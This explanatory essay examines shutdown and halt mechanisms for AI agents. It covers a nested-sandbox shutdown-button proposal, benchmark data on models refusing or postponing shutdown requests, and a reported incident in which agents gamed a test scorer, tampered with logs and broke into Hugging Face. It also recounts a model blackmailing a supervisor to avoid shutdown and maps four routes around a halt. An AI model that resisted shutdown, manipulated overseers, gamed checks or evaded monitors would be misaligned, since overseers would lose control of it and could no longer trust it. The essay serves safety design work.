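The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, with a simple shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox would be as strong as possible. The inner one would be deliberately weak, so that an AI with any dangerous ability could use it to reach the button quickly. For example, the developer could create a public web page that shuts the AI down if anybody visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted web access, or could persuade a person to visit the page, could stop itself immediately. A weaker AI would be unable to trigger the shutdown, so it would keep working.

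Conitzer raises most of the objections himself:

- The AI might do damage on the way to shutting down. It might delay while it makes success more certain, or create other AIs to ensure that it stays off.
- Operators might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox, until only a very dangerous AI could reach the button.
- People could come to depend on an AI that discovers how to shut itself down years later. He suggests escape puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.
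- The AI might waste its time looking for a way out. If shutdown is worth 100 to it and an hour's work is worth 1, it will keep looking as long as an hour's search has more than a 1% chance of success.
- Training might produce an AI that appears to have the goal but behaves differently outside the tests.

He also sketches a proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI under this scheme, and lists the assumptions it would need. Every dangerous combination of abilities must have a weaker version that is still enough to leave the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system with abilities between those two levels before building a stronger one. That system must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems.

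Conitzer admits these are strong assumptions. The last one may be the least realistic, since OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations in July 2026, two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service.

The valve also does not detect a missing safety component. If somebody deleted the invoice agent's gate, the AI would keep working unless the designer had set the deletion to open the inner sandbox. A thief who copied the weights could leave out the button, and would then have an AI with the goal of being shut down but no easy way to achieve it.

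### What happens when researchers ask models to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work. It used 150 tasks or sessions, six kinds of request and ten sampled positions in each recording, which gave 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. The paper counted postponing, refusing and continuing to work as non-compliance.

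Overall, models failed to comply with only 0.8% of requests during software repair tasks, 3.6% during command-line tasks and 1.4% in recordings of real developers at work. The table covers the command-line tasks. Its last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid an unauthorised request to stop in data that the agent was reading, so stopping was the wrong response.

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
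|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The last two columns show the usual trade-off between missed and false trips. Without a signature check, Gemini obeyed nearly every genuine request but stopped for most planted ones, while Qwen ignored all the planted requests and almost half the genuine ones. The check made most models more likely to comply with genuine requests. Biyani and colleagues did not repeat the planted requests with the check available, so their results don't show how much it would reduce false stops.

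Verification did not guarantee that a model would stop. In the developer recordings, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had learned that the signature was valid. Some models said that the task took priority or was nearly finished. When a warning about its computing budget ended with an order to terminate, Kimi treated the warning as a reason to work faster. These are the models' stated reasons and may not be the actual causes. On the command-line tasks, the most common explanation was that the request looked suspicious, and most of these responses came from Qwen.

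The tests have several limits. The program blocked any further commands, so nobody knows how far the models would have gone. The models could not tamper with the mechanism or stop someone from sending the request. Their goals came from the task, so the results are weak evidence about goals that a model might have acquired in training. Two other models judged the transcripts and rated the benchmark tasks as almost certainly tests. They were less sure about the developer recordings, giving them an average score of 0.79 out of 1 after the shutdown exchange.

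Thorstad thinks earlier experiments were also weak evidence. They involved few tasks and no serious harm, and some of the resistance may have come from unclear instructions. He cites work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in which three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down. This is a fair criticism of broad conclusions about AI, but operators will sometimes give unclear instructions too.

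Even a low rate of failing to stop matters for a kill switch that relies on the agent's cooperation. If 1,000 invoice agents behaved as Qwen did on the command-line tasks, about 117 would not stop when asked. A gate that withholds approval does not need that cooperation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis of what the agents did. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI over a total of six days.

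Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then worked together for days to make the test's scorer accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used an unauthorised message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says that 700 agents joined the attack and that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

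By both accounts of the incident, the agents were trying to pass a test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the test's answers. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. METR's later reconstruction put more emphasis on the agents' efforts to find out how the scorer worked.

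So the incident is good evidence that current agents can pursue a goal for days, study a mechanism in their way and act on what they learn, but weaker evidence that they want to avoid being switched off. An agent could still damage the halt mechanism without wanting to avoid shutdown. If a gate blocks the only route to finishing a task, the agent may treat it as another obstacle, as these agents treated the barriers around their test.

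At least one agent, quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, declined to take part and called another agent's activity malicious, but its refusal did not stop the attack. Good behaviour by most agents is therefore not enough if a few can reach the barrier and share what they find.

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This restriction matters because OpenAI itself says the behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR's report notes otherwise. One reader in the online discussion still objected to the terms of access and called for the independence that air-accident investigators have.

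OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails in the company's products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This may be true, but staff had received a correct alert in June and let the activity continue. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

### Four ways around a halt

An agent could get around a halt in four general ways.

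| Route | Design feature that addresses it | What the feature does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger does not see the act | Limits on measurable quantities, different kinds of monitor, and logs the agent cannot alter | Harm that stays within every limit and looks normal |
| The act happens outside the protected system | A single path to consequential actions, short-lived keys, and chips that need a licence | Copies of the model on older or smuggled chips |
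| People are persuaded to lift the halt | Several approvers, and conditions for restarting that staff set in advance | Approvers who all receive the same false information |
| The link to the halt is broken | A permit, so that a broken link stops the agent | An agent that can produce the permit itself |

A permit protects only against a broken link. Triggers need protection too. The July agents tried to tamper with logs, which shows why an agent must not be able to write to the records that a trigger uses.

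Persuasion is probably the hardest way around the halt for engineers to block. In an Anthropic experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The situation was artificial, but an agent that reads a company's email could find similar information that is real.

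Requiring several approvals helps, but less when the same false evidence could persuade every approver. Guillotine, the isolated computer described earlier, needs five of its seven administrators to agree before it relaxes its isolation. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each one independently, it would succeed about once in 5,700 attempts. But a forged report that convinced one administrator might convince all seven, and the AI's chance of success would then be close to 10%. At least one approver should therefore check the facts with evidence the AI has never handled.

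### Four layers that each fail one time in ten

The same problem affects the best-known attempt to apply reactor engineering to AI containment. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, proposes four layers of defence modelled on a nuclear plant:

1. Design the AI so that its failures are safe.
2. Limit its abilities, and stop it when it turns against its operators.
3. Isolate it from the outside world.
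4. Keep some means of stopping an AI that has escaped.

If each layer fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all four fail together with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Turchin also considers 30 measures that each fail 90% of the time. If these failures were independent too, all 30 measures would fail together only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). It is hard to believe that nearly useless measures would be so effective together, and this should cast doubt on the assumption that they fail independently.

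Turchin doubts it too. Drawing on an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, he notes that an agent powerful enough to get past one layer may be able to get past all of them, or find a way around the whole sequence.

Suppose one AI system in ten can defeat all four layers and the other nine can defeat none. A tester who checks each layer separately against many systems will find that each fails one time in ten. But all four also fail together one time in ten, a thousand times as often as multiplying their failure rates would predict. The shared cause is the AI's ability, so a fifth layer of similar difficulty would not help.

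Turchin therefore expects layered containment to work for an AI of roughly human ability but not for one far beyond it. He also recommends using the most general systems rarely. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tragic error, there is about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one. Rare use could be practical for an AI that answers occasional scientific questions, but the invoice agent, at five actions a second, would take 1,000 actions in under four minutes.

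Safety layers can fail together even when no one is attacking them. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes an American bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation sequence. The accident defeated three of its four safety mechanisms, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented an explosion. The switch was valuable because it could survive the event that disabled the other three.

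### What carries over from the reactor

Ee and colleagues recommend the nuclear principles of independence, diversity and redundancy, but argue that many specific nuclear measures do not transfer well to AI. Their reasons include the following:

- A reactor can return to a known safe state by shutting down.
- Reactors follow a fairly small number of well-understood designs, and their accidents tend to develop in similar ways. AI systems have many designs and can fail in many more ways.
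- Engineers can estimate failure rates for hardware more easily than for software.
- Reactor designs change slowly, while AI systems change quickly. Researchers also disclose about 20,000 new weaknesses in common software each year.
- AI developers face many adversaries who actively look for weak points.

They suggest cybersecurity as a better model. That is good advice for managing the risks of AI in general, which was their subject. The reactor comparison remains useful for halting a particular agent, because a designer can often specify a safe state for it, such as "no new payments", even if nobody can specify one for AI as a whole.

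Ee and colleagues consider human adversaries, but for a halt, the AI itself may also be one. An agent with a reason to continue can look for the weakest part of the halt mechanism and target it each time, whereas a reactor does not search its protection system for weaknesses. Dirt can make a trip breaker stick, but it collects there regardless of the breaker's importance.

| Reactor practice | If the agent is not trying to avoid the halt | If it is |
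|---|---|---|
| Loss of a signal causes the stop | Works after deletions, crashes and cut connections | Works if the agent cannot produce the signal or act without it |
| Protection is separate from the equipment it supervises | Prevents one fault from affecting both | Essential, because the agent could otherwise alter its own halt |
| Several identical channels | Reduce the effect of random faults | Add little, because one method may defeat them all |
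| Channels that work in different ways | Reduce shared faults | Require the agent to solve several problems, but a very capable one might |
| Tests that remove each component | Show that the halt works | Cover only the methods that the testers tried |
| Failure rates calculated from operating records | Possible after years of use | Misleading, because past failures do not predict a deliberate search |

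Most of the engineering lessons from reactors apply to AI systems, but the failure estimates do not. Those estimates are based on records of worn parts and drifting instruments, and they do not cover sabotage. Nuclear plants protect against saboteurs separately, with measures such as guards, locked cabinets and background checks. An AI operator needs similar protections against the AI itself, such as restricted credentials, isolation and records the AI cannot change.

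The comparison works best for accidents. If an engineer deletes the invoice agent's gate by mistake, the agent plays no part in the failure, and the permit requirement stops it for the same reason that a cut wire drops the control rods. The comparison is less reliable when the agent has other tools, a long time to explore and a reason to finish its task.

An operator can reduce all three. The operator can limit the invoice agent to the one payment service and the few records it needs, end each run after an hour, and erase any notes the agent has left. The hazards a reactor's protection system guards against can stay much the same for decades, but the invoice agent's halt may have to stop a more capable agent as soon as the company upgrades the model.
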